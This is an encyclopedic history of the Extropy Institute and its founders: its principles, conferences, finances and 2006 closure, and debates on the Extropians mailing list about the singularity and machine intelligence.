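# Max More, Natasha Vita-More and the Extropy Institute

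## What was the Extropy Institute, and what did it stand for?

The Extropy Institute (ExI) was a small American non-profit that promoted transhumanism, the view that people may and should use science and technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and fixed intelligence. It grew out of *Extropy*, a magazine that two graduate students in Los Angeles, Max More and Tom Bell, started in 1988. The institute held conferences, sent its members a newsletter, ran an email list and published More's statement of extropian values, the Principles of Extropy. It closed in 2006.

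### The ideas behind it

The word "transhumanism" is older than the institute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) traces it to the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote in 1957 of "man remaining man, but transcending himself". Max More gave the word a stronger sense in the magazine in 1990. He shared humanists' regard for reason, science and life in this world, but unlike most of them he expected technology to change human nature, and he wanted to steer towards a "posthuman" condition. The Extropy Institute's *Transhumanist FAQ* describes a posthuman as a being that would no longer age and would think and perceive beyond the human range, perhaps in a body that was no longer biological.

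Bell coined "extropy" in January 1988 while reading about entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. Posting to the institute's email list as T0Morrow (1997), he explained that he wanted a word for movement towards greater information, and that "negentropy" already had a narrow technical meaning. He did not claim to be the first to join the two roots. More defined extropy as how much intelligence, functional order and vitality a living or organisational system has, together with its capacity and drive to improve. His early definitions called it "a measure", but by December 1996, in *The current definition of "extropy"*, he was warning readers that it was a metaphor for things extropians value. The FAQ uses the sun to show that extropy is not simply entropy reversed, since the sun's burning raises entropy but life on Earth depends on it. The same FAQ's glossary still defines extropy as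 "a measure".

Many extropians had arranged for cryonics, the preservation of the dead at low temperature in the hope that later medicine can revive them. More was the first person in Europe to sign up with the American cryonics firm Alcor. The usual argument for signing up came from Ralph Merkle, a cryptographer and nanotechnologist, who set out four cases in a table. A person who signs up lives if cryonics works and is dead if it does not, while a person who does not sign up is dead either way, so according to the table signing up cannot leave anyone worse off. The table omits the price, however, and someone who thinks the chance of revival is low enough may reasonably spend the money on something else. The FAQ answered that the chance is small but not zero, whereas burial and cremation offer none.

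The last background idea is the singularity, the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge's term for a point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future impossible to foresee. The reasoning goes back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any human could design even better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". Vinge predicted in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Extropians never had to believe in the singularity, and the FAQ acknowledges that some transhumanists did not find the notion useful.

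### The magazine and the founding date

More, born Max O'Connor in Bristol, moved from Oxford to the University of Southern California in 1987 to take a doctorate in philosophy. There he met Bell, who wrote as T.O. Morrow. According to the AI researcher Ben Goertzel in *The Extropian Creed* (2000), they published 50 copies of the first issue of *Extropy* in August or September 1988. Aaron van Wirdum gives the same number of copies in Reason's *How 1990s Libertarians Laid the Groundwork for Cryptocurrency* (2024). Goertzel put the later readership at several thousand subscribers.

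Seventeen printed issues appeared between 1988 and 1996. Reboil's *Extropy*, a wiki entry on the magazine, lists their contents. Early issues had pieces on psychedelics, monogamy and love as a contract, along with "Deep Anarchy" and "Our Enemy, 'The State'". Later issues focused more on technology and economics. J. Storrs Hall wrote six articles, mostly about nanotechnology (building machines at the scale of molecules). The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote two, and Merkle wrote on "uploading", the transfer of a mind to a computer. The economist Robin Hanson proposed markets in which people would bet on disputed ideas, and Simon D. Levy's series on neural networks reached seven parts. The magazine also regularly covered digital money. Hal Finney explained electronic cash in issue 10, the cover of issue 15 showed a mock banknote for "Fifteen Hayeks" with a portrait of the free-market economist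 Friedrich Hayek, and Nick Szabo described "smart contracts" in issue 16.

In March 1997 More (1997), in *Extropy Institute information*, announced that the magazine would move to the web with issue 18, due that July.

The institute's own documents give different dates for its founding. Natasha Vita-More, its last president, wrote in the closing letter, the Extropy Institute's *Next Steps* (2006), that More and Bell formed it in 1990. Van Wirdum also gives 1990, and counts the futurist writer FM-2030 as a third founding member. The FAQ gives 1988, and a mission statement of the Extropy Institute that More posted in November 1997 gives 1992. Most of the conflict disappears once 1988 is understood as the year the magazine began, not the institute. The magazine's ninth issue, published between issue 6 (1990) and issue 10 (early 1993), carried an article by More headed "Extropy Institute (ExI)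 Launches". More also signed as the institute's Executive Director on a version of his principles dated 7 August 1992, which the Lifeboat Foundation later reposted. Most likely, the founders formed the institute in 1990 and launched it publicly around 1992.

### The Principles of Extropy

Max More revised his principles several times. The fullest late version, 3.11, dates from 2003 and has seven principles. In *Principles of Extropy*, More (2003) presented them as values and said they "do not specify particular beliefs, technologies, or policies". Readers could accept, change or reject each one separately.

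1. Perpetual Progress. People should keep seeking more intelligence, wisdom and effectiveness and an open-ended lifespan, and should treat present-day humanity as a stage between its animal past and a posthuman future. More thought economic growth could continue alongside a healthy environment, with space as a further source of energy and materials.
2. Self-Transformation. Individuals should improve themselves ethically, intellectually and physically, with technology among the means. They may try to improve others only by example and persuasion.
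3. Practical Optimism. Positive expectations should lead to action. More set this against faith, in which people wait for God, the state or extraterrestrials to deliver a better future.
4. Intelligent Technology. Technology is a means to better lives and has no value as an end in itself. More allowed that powerful technologies call for careful development, but he called timidity and stagnation "ignoble".
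5. Open Society. Societies should protect the freedom to speak, criticise and experiment, and should disperse power. People may join strict or hierarchical communities if they are free to leave them.
6. Self-Direction. Each person should think independently and take responsibility for their own life, and should respect the same freedom in others.
7. Rational Thinking. Reason and questioning come before faith and dogma, and extropians should apply this to their own beliefs.

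These values are so general that they leave a lot open. For example, Max More advised steering "between complacency and recklessness", which is hard to dispute but does not tell anyone whether to permit a given experiment. He did not offer a rule for such decisions until 2004, with the Proactionary Principle.

The seven principles replaced an earlier set of five, whose initials spelled "BEST DO IT SO": Boundless Expansion, Self-Transformation, Dynamic Optimism, Intelligent Technology and Spontaneous Order. Version 2.6 of *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) still has these five. In version 3.0, More (1998) renamed three of them and made Self-Direction and Rational Thinking separate principles, though much of their content had previously been under Self-Transformation.

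The largest change was from Spontaneous Order to Open Society. A spontaneous order arises from many separate decisions without a planner, as prices do in a market, and the idea came to More from Hayek. In 1996 he wrote that the free market "embodied" this principle. He also listed democracy, together with tribalism, feudalism and authoritarianism, among the systems people were "evolving away from". By 1998 he had removed both statements. The phrase "open society" is associated with the philosopher Karl Popper, and More added Popper's book of that name to the reading list. Under the new heading he wrote that extropians could pursue their goals in many types of open social order and had no ultimate attachment to any economic structure. He made smaller edits in the same direction, changing "market-mediated" environmentalism to "non-coercive" environmentalism and "the market price system" to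 "an effective economic system". He still called coercion unacceptable, as he had in 1996, whether for the good of the whole or for the protection of the individual.

The move from Dynamic to Practical Optimism was mostly a change of tone. In 1998 More added that this optimism was "also realism" and dropped a sentence about the singularity. He kept the rallying cry "Forward! Upward! Outward!" in that revision, but by 2003 he had replaced it with a suggestion to try again with a fresh approach. The lifespan that extropians sought was "unlimited" in 1996, "indefinite" in 1998 and "open-ended" in 2003. Over the same years More replaced the word "Extropianism" with "the philosophy of extropy", because he thought an "ism" suggested a closed doctrine.

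### Members and conferences

Membership cost $30 a year in the United States in 1997, or $25 for full-time students and $100 for "sustaining" members. Members received the newsletter, *Exponent*, which carried news of the movement and its activists. They also got discounts on conferences, back issues, tapes and T-shirts. People arranged meetings through local email lists for the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and the East Coast, and the main Extropians list was open to anyone. In March 1997, More wrote in *Extropy Institute* (1997) that the institute would concentrate on networking, and he offered the newsletter free to anyone who asked.

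The most visible activity was the series of five Extro conferences. The details below come from the Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits* page.

| Conference | Year and place | Theme | Keynote speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extro 1 | 1994, Sunnyvale | Transhumanist thought | Hans Moravec, roboticist |
| Extro 2 | 1995, Santa Monica | Transhumanist thought | Marvin Minsky, AI pioneer |
| Extro 3 | 1997, San Jose | The future of the body and brain; future infrastructure | Eric Drexler, nanotechnology theorist |
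| Extro 4 | 1999, Berkeley | Life extension and genetic engineering | Max More |
| Extro 5 | 2001, San Jose | Shaping things to come | Ray Kurzweil, inventor and futurist |

The early programmes were broad. The first included talks on the endocrinology of ageing, polycentric law (law from competing providers) and "Five Things You Can Do to Fight Entropy Now", as well as a panel on how extropians could avoid becoming dogmatic. Extro 4 was much narrower. Working scientists such as Cynthia Kenyon and Judith Campisi spoke on the biology of ageing, and the organisers replaced many of the solo talks with debates. In 2001 the organisers described Extro 5 as part of a "cultural counter-offensive" against critics of biotechnology and global markets, among whom they named the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had called for limits on dangerous research. Its programme included a panel on "Ensuring Friendly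 Super-Intelligence", with Eliezer Yudkowsky among the speakers.

### How the press saw the group

The science writer Ed Regis profiled the extropians in "Meet the Extropians", published in *Wired* in October 1994. More told the magazine about his early dreams of X-ray vision and walking through walls, and said his new surname was a "constant reminder to keep moving forward". Van Wirdum, who draws on that interview, describes a Californian subculture with a logo of five arrows spiralling outwards, a handshake that ended with both arms flung upwards, and parties where some guests dressed as space colonists.

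The *Observer* in London put the group on its cover on 26 March 1995. For *The Tomorrow People*, Jim McClellan (1995) attended a members' meeting in a flat in Culver City. The article's headline text called the extropians a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult". McClellan reported that the institute was an office upstairs in More's apartment, with about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people reading the email list. More admitted that it was just scraping by. At the 1997 rate, 360 ordinary American members would have paid a total of about $10,800 a year. McClellan made fun of the plan for an extropian news programme, which reminded him of Soviet tractor reports. But he found More calm and persuasive, and noted that scientists in respectable American laboratories were discussing the same ideas.

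Apart from immortality, McClellan focused most on politics. More told him that the air and the oceans suffered because anyone could pollute them without paying, and that private owners would use them more rationally. When asked whether the extropian future was only for the rich, More said the benefits would reach everyone in the long run.

### A philosophy of technology or a libertarian one?

Goertzel made the political complaint in full in 2000. He thought the vast majority of extropians were radical libertarians who wanted to abolish all or nearly all government, and that their creed could be called "libertarian transhumanism" with little loss of meaning. His moral objection was that extropians claimed unregulated technology would eventually help the poor, but wrote so little about how that he doubted they took it seriously. His worst example was a 1993 interview in which Moravec called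 the social effects of robots "largely irrelevant", since robots would leave humans behind like the second stage of a rocket.

The Moravec quotation is weak evidence about the institute. Goertzel himself granted that Moravec was playing devil's advocate, and More's 1998 text discusses benevolence at length, describing it as a disposition to help others, not a duty of sacrifice. The charge of libertarianism is better founded. The 1996 principles were openly pro-market, and their list of ten core books included Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, a case for replacing the state with markets. A year later More advertised the magazine with articles on "how to abolish income tax". Libertarians recognised the institute as one of their own. When it closed, a writer in Liberty and Power's *Extropy Institute closing doors* (2006) called it one of the most intriguing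 "libertarian organizations". Reason's *Extropy Institute Closes* was more careful, describing the institute as formally avoiding any political philosophy but attracting many libertarian supporters.

More had an argument for combining technological optimism with libertarianism. Following Hayek, he held that the knowledge needed for innovation is scattered among many people, so no group of experts can plan progress and a free society will discover more. He added that people who want to experiment on their own bodies need a state that will let them. These are reasons for a technological optimist to distrust central planning. They give much less reason to oppose taxation, public research or a welfare state, all of which can exist in a society that leaves people free to experiment.

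The Extropy Institute's FAQ concedes part of this. It says the principles contain no detailed political doctrine and that their fit with political views is "loose, but not infinitely so". An extropian might support state subsidies for basic science, some regulation, or public provision of services that markets supply badly. Another might want a minimal state, or no state monopoly on law. But the FAQ says there could be no "Stalinist or socialist or fascist or theocratic" extropians, because such views conflict with the principles of Open Society and Self-Direction.

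This range is wider than Goertzel's description of the membership, and it includes people whom few would call libertarians. The exclusion of socialists is harder to defend. It depends on defining socialism as central control of all economic activity, and the FAQ treats transhumanists who called themselves "democratic" as socialists under another name, intent on using government power to enforce equality. Many democratic socialists and nearly all social democrats would reject that description of their aims. A social democrat who wanted high taxes, public hospitals and complete freedom of research could accept most of the 2003 principles as written, but would still disagree with the general preference for markets that the FAQ attributes to extropians.

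## Who ran the institute, and why did it close?

Max More ran the Extropy Institute for most of its life, first as executive director and then as president. Natasha Vita-More was president when it closed in 2006. The institute was short of money by 2000 at the latest, and from 2002 the World Transhumanist Association (WTA) was doing much of the same work for lower dues. The lack of money and the competition probably explain the closure better than the official reason, which was that the institute had essentially finished its job.

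### The change of president

Vita-More's biographies give different dates for her presidency: 2000 to 2005 in Rhizome's *Natasha Vita-More*, 2001 to 2006 in Leonardo's *Natasha Vita-More*, and 2002 to 2005 in her CV, *Natasha Vita More*. Humanity Plus, an organisation she later led, says she became president "soon" after she met More in 1992.

Messages from the time rule out most of these dates. More signed as president in February 2002, when he relaunched the magazine on the institute's website. James Hughes, a bioethicist and the WTA's secretary, sent out that organisation's newsletter. In *WTA News September 22, 2002*, Hughes (2002) still called More president and described Vita-More as the director of an arts group. He described her the same way in *WTA News December 16, 2002* (Hughes, 2002). Extropy Institute's *Extropy release 02202004* (2004) lists her as president, so she took over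 between September 2002 and February 2004, most likely in 2003. She also signed the closing letter as president in May 2006, so the biographies that end her term in 2005 end it too early.

| Period | Head of the institute | Others in office |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1990s | Max More, executive director | Tom Bell, co-founder |
| By 1996 to at least September 2002 | Max More, president | E. Shaun Russell, operations officer from 2000; Greg Burch, vice-president in 2002 |
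| By February 2004 to the closure in 2006 | Natasha Vita-More, president | Max More, still a director around the time of the change |

Bell was involved mainly at the beginning. He was still posting to the email list in 1997, but by then More alone was signing the institute's notices. Bell was not on the board around 2003, though it is unclear exactly when he stepped back.

### The board and the advisers

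According to the Extropy Institute's FAQ, the directors governed the institute and made its management decisions. Around 2003 the six directors were Vita-More, More, Greg Burch, Robert Bradbury, Mark Miller and David McFadzean. Burch was the vice-president, and he used that title in a September 2002 post telling racists they were not welcome on the institute's mailing list. McFadzean had become the list's administrator in 1996. Bradbury and Miller had backgrounds in computing. José Cordeiro, a Venezuelan futurist, was a director by the time the institute closed.

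A separate Council of Advisors had eight members and no power to govern. It included Ray Kurzweil, Marvin Minsky, the gerontologist Roy Walford, the engineer Bart Kosko and Gregory Stock, who wrote about the genetic redesign of humans. The institute chose its advisors for guidance in particular fields, and their names gave a very small organisation some standing. Kurzweil, Minsky, Walford and Stock also helped as keynote speakers at the institute's online summit in 2004, but nothing suggests that Kurzweil or Minsky helped run the institute.

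A third group, which the FAQ calls the Executive Advisory/Action Team, did most of the daily work. Its fourteen members helped with networking, resources and operations. They included Russell, who had taken over membership administration in 2000, and Ziana Astralos, who maintained the institute's website and edited the relaunched magazine.

### What More and Vita-More brought

More supplied the institute's philosophy. Besides the Principles, he wrote a doctoral dissertation, *The Diachronic Self*, completed at the University of Southern California in 1995. In it he examines what death is and what about a person continues through great change. Anyone who hopes to wake from cryonic preservation, or to move their mind to a computer, needs an answer to the second question. He also edited the magazine for eight years. In April 1998 he handed that job to Alexander "Sasha" Chislenko and stayed on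 as editor-in-chief (More, *New Main Editor for Extropy Online*, 1998).

He also usually spoke for the institute in public. In July 2002 CNN gave him less than two hours' notice to defend cryonics on *Crossfire* against the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno. The court fight over the remains of the baseball player Ted Williams had prompted the debate.

Vita-More came from the arts. She made a short film, *Breaking Away*, before she began interviewing futurists in Los Angeles. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Special Report* dates her Transhuman Manifesto to 1983. From 1987 she produced a cable television programme about the future. She also founded and directed Transhumanist Arts and Culture, which held discussion meetings at the Getty in Los Angeles. Hughes reported in September 2002 that this group had passed 1,000 members, compared with about 360 for the institute in 1995. The comparison is rough because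 the arts group may have counted people who paid nothing.

Her best-known work is Primo Posthuman, a design for a whole-body prosthesis that she began in 1997 and kept revising. By August 2001 she was calling the current version "Primo 3M+ 2001". It is a picture of a replacement body designed for a very long life, and no one could have built it because it drew on nanotechnology and artificial intelligence that did not exist. But it gave journalists an image to publish, and *Wired*, *The New York Times* and *Harper's Bazaar* all featured it. The Principles describe overcoming biological limits in general terms, and Primo showed what one result might look like.

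Vita-More also moved the institute towards public campaigning. The last Extro conference took place in 2001. By August of that year, she was adding the Progress Action Coalition, a campaign group, to her signature, and by late 2002 she was its director. As president of the institute, she chaired the 2004 summit, which set out to answer conservative critics of biotechnology. The institute's *Artists for Smart Biotechnology! Press Release* included plans for a policy statement and course materials for schools and colleges. The institute had mostly brought sympathetic people together in its first decade, but it was now trying to influence people who disagreed, which usually takes more money and staff.

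### Money and members

By November 1997 the Extropy Institute had raised ordinary American membership from $30 a year to $95, with a student rate of $30. It had also added "benefactors", who gave $500 a year for three years or $750 for one. If all 360 members from 1995 had stayed and paid the full new rate, they would have brought in about $34,000 a year, barely enough to pay one person before any spending on conferences. The August 1997 conference had drawn 165 people.

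The institute was also falling behind schedule. By the time the new dues came in, the web version of the magazine, due in July 1997, was not expected until late November. The institute planned its fourth conference for August 1998 but held it in 1999.

The clearest account of the institute's finances is More's apology to a member who had complained on the email list in October 2000 that the institute did not respond to people who paid it. More (2000), in *ExI memberships*, replied that he could understand the frustration. He wrote that he had not been an employee of the institute for "quite some time" and now worked for a consulting firm. The institute, he said, had "extremely limited funds". Members had just received their first email update in a while, and volunteers were still working on a members' database. Anyone who had missed the 1999 conference and felt short-changed could ask for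 a free extra year. More also wanted the institute to depend less on him.

A year later things had improved somewhat, and a new issue of the newsletter had gone out. But in *EXI*, More (2001) asked the list's subscribers why they had not joined the institute. He asked what discouraged them, what the institute failed to offer, and what held back those who meant to contribute but never did. He described giving money as a contribution to the institute's "survival and growth".

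More gave no membership total or income figure in either message, so it is impossible to say whether the institute was shrinking, or how fast. But he was probably right when he told members that it had almost no money, because the president of a membership organisation has every reason to make it sound healthy.

### The rise of the World Transhumanist Association

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the WTA in 1998. Its first task was to organise an international group to write the Transhumanist Declaration and an FAQ, and it did little else until 2002, when it incorporated as a non-profit, introduced dues and held its first full board election. Fifteen candidates from six countries stood for ten seats. Yudkowsky (2002) reported the results, including his own re-election, in *News of the World Transhumanist Association*.

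Many of the people involved were already extropians. Astralos, Hal Finney and Mike Treder won seats on the new board. Finney had written for *Extropy*, and Treder's signature in *CRN Forms Board of Advisors* shows that he was later on the institute's action team as well. More and Vita-More belonged to the wider group that had adopted the WTA's constitution and elected its interim board, and in September 2002 the members made them both honorary vice-chairs.

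Hughes (2002), in *WTA Officers and Membership*, offered to make the institute a WTA affiliate, with one vote, for $25 a year. The WTA's local chapters had the same terms, so the offer, though friendly, would have given the original transhumanist organisation the standing of a local club inside a newer one. Individual membership also cost $25, or $10 for people who were students, retired, unemployed or living in a developing country. The institute had been asking $95 five years earlier.

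Hughes argued for what he called "democratic transhumanism", a label the institute dismissed in its FAQ as socialism under another name. In January 2002 Hughes complained that people kept confusing his views with the WTA's, and he pointed to the extropians "at all levels of decision-making" as proof that no single faction controlled the WTA.

The WTA then grew quickly. By the end of 2002 it had active groups in Toronto, New York and Chicago, and people were organising others in Venezuela, Hungary, Ukraine, Nigeria and Beijing. It published a journal and a web magazine, and it was preparing a conference at Yale for June 2003, with Vita-More among the speakers. According to its FAQ of about 2003, the institute was planning a sixth Extro conference, but it never held one.

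Losing members to the WTA probably didn't start the institute's decline. In October 2000, More was already apologising for the institute's lack of money and activity, over a year before the WTA had dues or an elected board. People could also belong to both groups, and several of the most active did.

The argument that the WTA took over the institute's purpose is much stronger. By 2003 transhumanists could join the WTA, attend its conference, read its journal and meet other members nearby. The institute still had its email list, its philosophy and More's reputation, but people could use the list without paying and read the Principles without joining. A revived institute would have had to compete for the same volunteers, some of whom were already working for the WTA.

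### The closure of 2006

In *Extropy Institute's Future*, Vita-More (2006) announced on 3 May that the board had voted unanimously to close the institute. The institute considered its mission "essentially completed", and its website would become a library on the history and future of transhumanism. For the factors behind the decision, she referred members to a Strategic Plan. The letter does not mention money or the WTA.

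She listed three goals from the institute's past: to develop a philosophy, to encourage debate about improving the human condition, and to build a culture of activists who would take these ideas to the public. The institute had certainly done something towards each, but debate and activism are never finished. In 1997 it had also stated a more ambitious aim, which was to help individuals extend their lives, augment their intelligence and improve their communities. That aim was clearly not essentially completed in 2006.

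Vita-More also wrote in the letter that the Proactionary Principle, More's rule for decisions about technology, had the most potential of the institute's ideas to serve humanity, and that the next step was to make it known worldwide and build a network around it. An organisation with money and staff would normally take on a project that large itself. The board chose to close the institute instead, which suggests it no longer thought the institute was useful for such work, perhaps because of the cost, the competition or tiredness. This is an inference, but it fits More's messages of 2000 and 2001 better than the official reason does.

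Some sympathetic observers were sceptical as well. Liberty and Power's notice put "victory" in quotation marks. *Chapter's End*, a post on the longevity blog Fight Aging!, called the announcement a "post-hoc official stamp" on something that had ended a few years earlier. The post dated that end to when it became clear that the institute would not attempt the kind of expansion the Foresight Nanotech Institute had managed.

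The same author thought the claim of success was partly true. Around the time of the Proactionary Principle, he had told More and Vita-More privately that the institute had essentially achieved its original goals. Radical life extension, once a subject for small groups, was now on the evening news, and large fundraising efforts were under way. He had come to the longevity movement through the institute's forums, so he was hardly neutral, but he had no obvious reason to date its end early. The conference that never happened supports his early date. The 2004 summit counts somewhat against it, since the institute could still organise a public event two years before it closed.

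Not everyone saw the WTA as a suitable successor. In the comments on that post, Simon Young, who had written a transhumanist manifesto, announced a rival "World Transhumanist Society" for people who rejected what he called Marxist domination of the WTA. His description was badly exaggerated, given how many extropians had helped to run the WTA, but his announcement suggests that some libertarian transhumanists missed having an organisation of their own.

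According to the institute's website, it closed in late 2006, several months after the letter. The dates probably differ because the board announced its decision in May but still had to turn the website into a library and wind up a tax-exempt corporation.

### Later careers

Bell became a law professor at Chapman University in California, where he has written about copyright and privately governed communities. More was president of the cryonics firm Alcor from 2011 to 2020, according to Munk Debates' *Max More*. He then moved to Biostasis Technologies, which works in the same field. In 2013 More and Vita-More published *The Transhumanist Reader*, a collection of essays they edited.

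Vita-More earned a master's degree in future studies at the University of Houston in 2006 and later a doctorate at the University of Plymouth. She taught at the University of Advancing Technology from 2013 to 2020. In 2015 she and a colleague published an experiment in which nematode worms kept a learned memory after being vitrified and revived. Vitrification is the ice-free preservation that cryonics firms aim for. The WTA renamed itself Humanity+ in 2008. Vita-More chaired it from 2011 to 2018 and was then its executive director until August 2024, when she became president emeritus.

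## What happened on the Extropians list, and what came of it?

The Extropians list started in 1991, was later renamed extropy-chat, and continued after the institute closed. Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom posted there in the 1990s, before any of them was well known. They argued about how quickly machine intelligence would change the world, and continued the argument elsewhere for decades. The list's best-documented effect was helping a small number of people find each other. It is much harder to show that Bitcoin or the study of AI risk came out of it.

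### How the list worked

Perry Metzger, a computer security specialist, started the list but soon handed it over, as More (1996) recalled in *History/archive of list*. By April 1993 Harry Shapiro was its administrator. In his signature on *The mysterious mailing list* (Shapiro, 1993), he described the list as "Private Communication for the Extropian Community since 1991". In July 1996 the list moved to a server that David McFadzean managed, and new posts began appearing in a public web archive.

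Until then, all posts had been private. Freeman (1996) wrote in *History/archive of list* that subscribers needed the author's permission to forward a post. Publishing the old posts would have meant asking everyone who had written one, so he considered anything valuable in them "essentially lost". A subscriber whom Yudkowsky (1999) quoted in *Nextropians* said the early list was also for paying members only.

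The rule let people speak frankly with less fear that their employers would hear of it. More confirmed that this had been one consideration. But he agreed with Freeman that an anonymous remailer, which hides an email's sender, protected people better than trusting every subscriber to keep quiet. He gave this as one reason for the change.

When Yudkowsky heard in June 1999 that nobody had kept the early posts, he compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More told him to relax, and wrote in *Nextropians* (More, 1999) that he had practically everything since the list began, "in 1991 or 1992". The public archive still starts in 1996, so outsiders cannot easily check claims about what members said first in the early years.

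Traffic varied enormously. For most of 1993 the list was busier than that of the cypherpunks, who wanted to protect privacy with cryptography. Members complained about the noise, and the administrators tried ratings and quotas for posters, without success. By early 1994 Metzger and Timothy May, a founder of the cypherpunks, had left. In *Extropians List Statistics 5/23*, Wilson (1994) forwarded the official figures for 23 May to 3 June 1994, which show 24 messages from 21 people. The public archive, however, is much busier. In *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, Boyd Kane, who put a searchable copy online in 2026, counted about 130,000 messages from 2,000 authors over roughly eight years, or about 45 messages a day. With extropy-chat added, the total is 256,000 messages over 20 years.

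The institute kept adjusting the list's rules. *Extropians list to become two lists* describes More's May 1998 plan to create a separate list for paid-up members and leave the existing one open. According to *Extropians Mailing List*, by late 2000 new subscribers had to give a phone number and home address because of personal attacks, although the lists remained free and unmoderated. The old list later developed technical problems and restarted on a new platform as extropy-chat, with many of the same people.

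### Hanson, betting markets and the singularity

Hanson was already known to extropians for idea futures, the betting markets he had proposed in the magazine. If a ticket pays $1 when a claim is true, someone who thinks the claim has a 70% chance will buy below 70 cents and sell above it, so the market price works as a shared estimate of the probability. People who know better can make money by correcting it. But somebody has to judge the outcome, and a bet on something fifty years away ties up money for fifty years, a problem for a group so interested in the distant future. In 1995, the Observer called Hanson chief among the magazine's thinkers.

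In 1998 Hanson tried to make the discussion of the singularity more rigorous. He thought it wandered too much for anyone to examine one idea properly, so he asked people to concentrate on Vernor Vinge's version. As he explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he invited 34 people to comment, including I. J. Good, Marvin Minsky and the physicist Freeman Dyson, and 13 of the 34 did. Vinge replied to them, and an open debate followed on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September. Fifteen of the messages survive in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998).

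### The argument about machine intelligence

Participants first debated Vinge's suggestion that progress would accelerate because computers can run simulations faster than brains can. Hanson took this to mean that progress depends on processor speed. He objected that economic growth had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and that computers had become enormously faster over the last century without much effect on growth.

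Hal Finney, a cryptography programmer, replied that computers still supplied too little of the world's thinking power to matter. He expected them to dominate it within a few decades. If they also had problem-solving methods as good as people's, he thought, the ability to solve problems might grow by a similar factor. Hanson answered that even if computing power drove the whole economy, it would double perhaps every two years at current rates. That would be extraordinarily fast by historical standards, but he was not sure it was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

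Yudkowsky's essay "Staring into the Singularity" argued that faster computers would speed up their own improvement. Suppose that researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. Once the researchers are themselves computers, they can do the next two years' thinking in one year, the next in six months, and so on. These times add up to four years (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4), by which point computing power would be infinite.

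Hanson asked what was supposed to determine the doubling time. If it was humanity's total thinking power, doubling times should have fallen as the population tripled after 1930, and they had not. If it was the number of people in hardware research, doubling that number next year should halve the doubling time, which nobody would expect.

Yudkowsky conceded that the sum was an illustration and that the doublings could not continue forever. His real argument was that once technology can improve intelligence, positive feedback makes the rate of progress depend on how much progress has already happened, so the human record is a poor guide. Damien Sullivan, another subscriber, pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, which produced steady exponential growth. He saw no reason for it to become explosive.

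The thread did not settle this central question. Feedback produces an explosion only if the help each improvement gives with the next outweighs the growing difficulty of the remaining problems. Hanson's figures are good evidence against Yudkowsky's calculation, but they come from a period when human researchers did nearly all the thinking. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over much the same question at length in 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, and economists have since studied whether new ideas are getting harder to find.

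Other posts anticipated later arguments. Sullivan suggested that firms and markets were already a kind of superintelligence, since no single person can fully understand a Boeing 747. Finney asked whether people could predict anything about minds far above their own. He wrote that butterflies successfully avoid humans without understanding them, so people might get a few simple things right about posthumans. Michael Lorrey thought the singularity was a horizon that would recede as people became more intelligent. Vinge answered that the change would probably be as great as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, and that people might not remain the same individuals through it.

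Vinge also distinguished a "hard takeoff" from a "soft takeoff", terms that people still use for a sudden or a gradual transition to superhuman AI. He thought a very hard takeoff was the most likely outcome, and the next most likely was no singularity at all, because programmers would fail to manage the complexity of software. He insisted only that superhuman intelligence was plausible within a few years if technical progress continued, and that the progress that followed would be harder to understand than any before it.

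Hanson gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle" and complaining that Vinge's concept amounted to big changes once there were superhumans. On 18 September, in *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) asked why he could find no coherent published analysis of a very rapid transition if so many experts expected one. Yudkowsky replied to the whole debate with a parody of the King James Bible in which each expert, Yudkowsky included, saw the singularity in terms of his own field.

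The selected posts contain very little about danger. The participants discussed how fast a superhuman machine would appear and whether they could understand it, but hardly anyone asked how to give it acceptable goals, which later became the central question in AI risk research. Adrian Tymes, who posted on both the old list and the new one, remarked in 2026 that self-improving AI is no longer hypothetical there, because examples now exist that at least technically qualify.

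### Yudkowsky changes his mind

Yudkowsky had just turned 19 when he took part in the 1998 debate, and he wanted the singularity to come soon. He wrote that he believed it would happen because "I, personally, think I can do it." He told the list that with a computer as powerful as the human brain and "the assistance of a Manhattan Project", he thought he could build an intelligence of superhuman scientific ability within five years. He expected the singularity to follow between an hour and a year later.

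Yudkowsky never got a Manhattan Project, so his forecast was never tested. On 1 September 1999, in *History of ExI and Foresight?* (Yudkowsky 1999), he asked the list how the Extropy Institute and the Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology, had begun. He wanted to know who had founded them, where their first money came from, how they found volunteers and what their charters said. He added that readers could guess why he was asking but should not take it as a promise. In 2000 he and two supporters founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, whose original aim was to bring about superhuman AI sooner.

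His aims then changed. He had assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and do it. He came to think that such a machine could still pursue goals that were disastrous for people, so someone had to solve the problem of its goals first. That problem was already his subject at Extro 5 in 2001. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival*, he once argued on the list for a fast AI explosion and now regards advanced AI as a major existential risk. He wants AI research to stop indefinitely.

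### Bostrom on risk and anthropic reasoning

Bostrom posted occasionally while he was a student in London. Two of Bostrom's ideas came up in Hanson's debate. The first was that uploaded minds, together with nanotechnology, could bring about very rapid change. Hanson set this aside because he thought Vinge had rejected it, but Vinge said he had not, and added that uploading avoids most people's reasons for thinking superhuman intelligence is impossible. The second was the "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

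In the same years Bostrom worked on anthropic reasoning, which deals with evidence that people can have only because they exist to observe it. Its best-known puzzle is the doomsday argument. Suppose that about 60 billion people have been born so far, and that a person living now is equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence of all human births. Then there is a 95% chance that this person is not among the first 5%, in which case fewer than 1.2 trillion people will ever live. Bostrom did not accept this as proof of early extinction. In *Anthropic Bias*, published in 2002, he examined the assumption behind the argument, especially which observers people should count themselves among.

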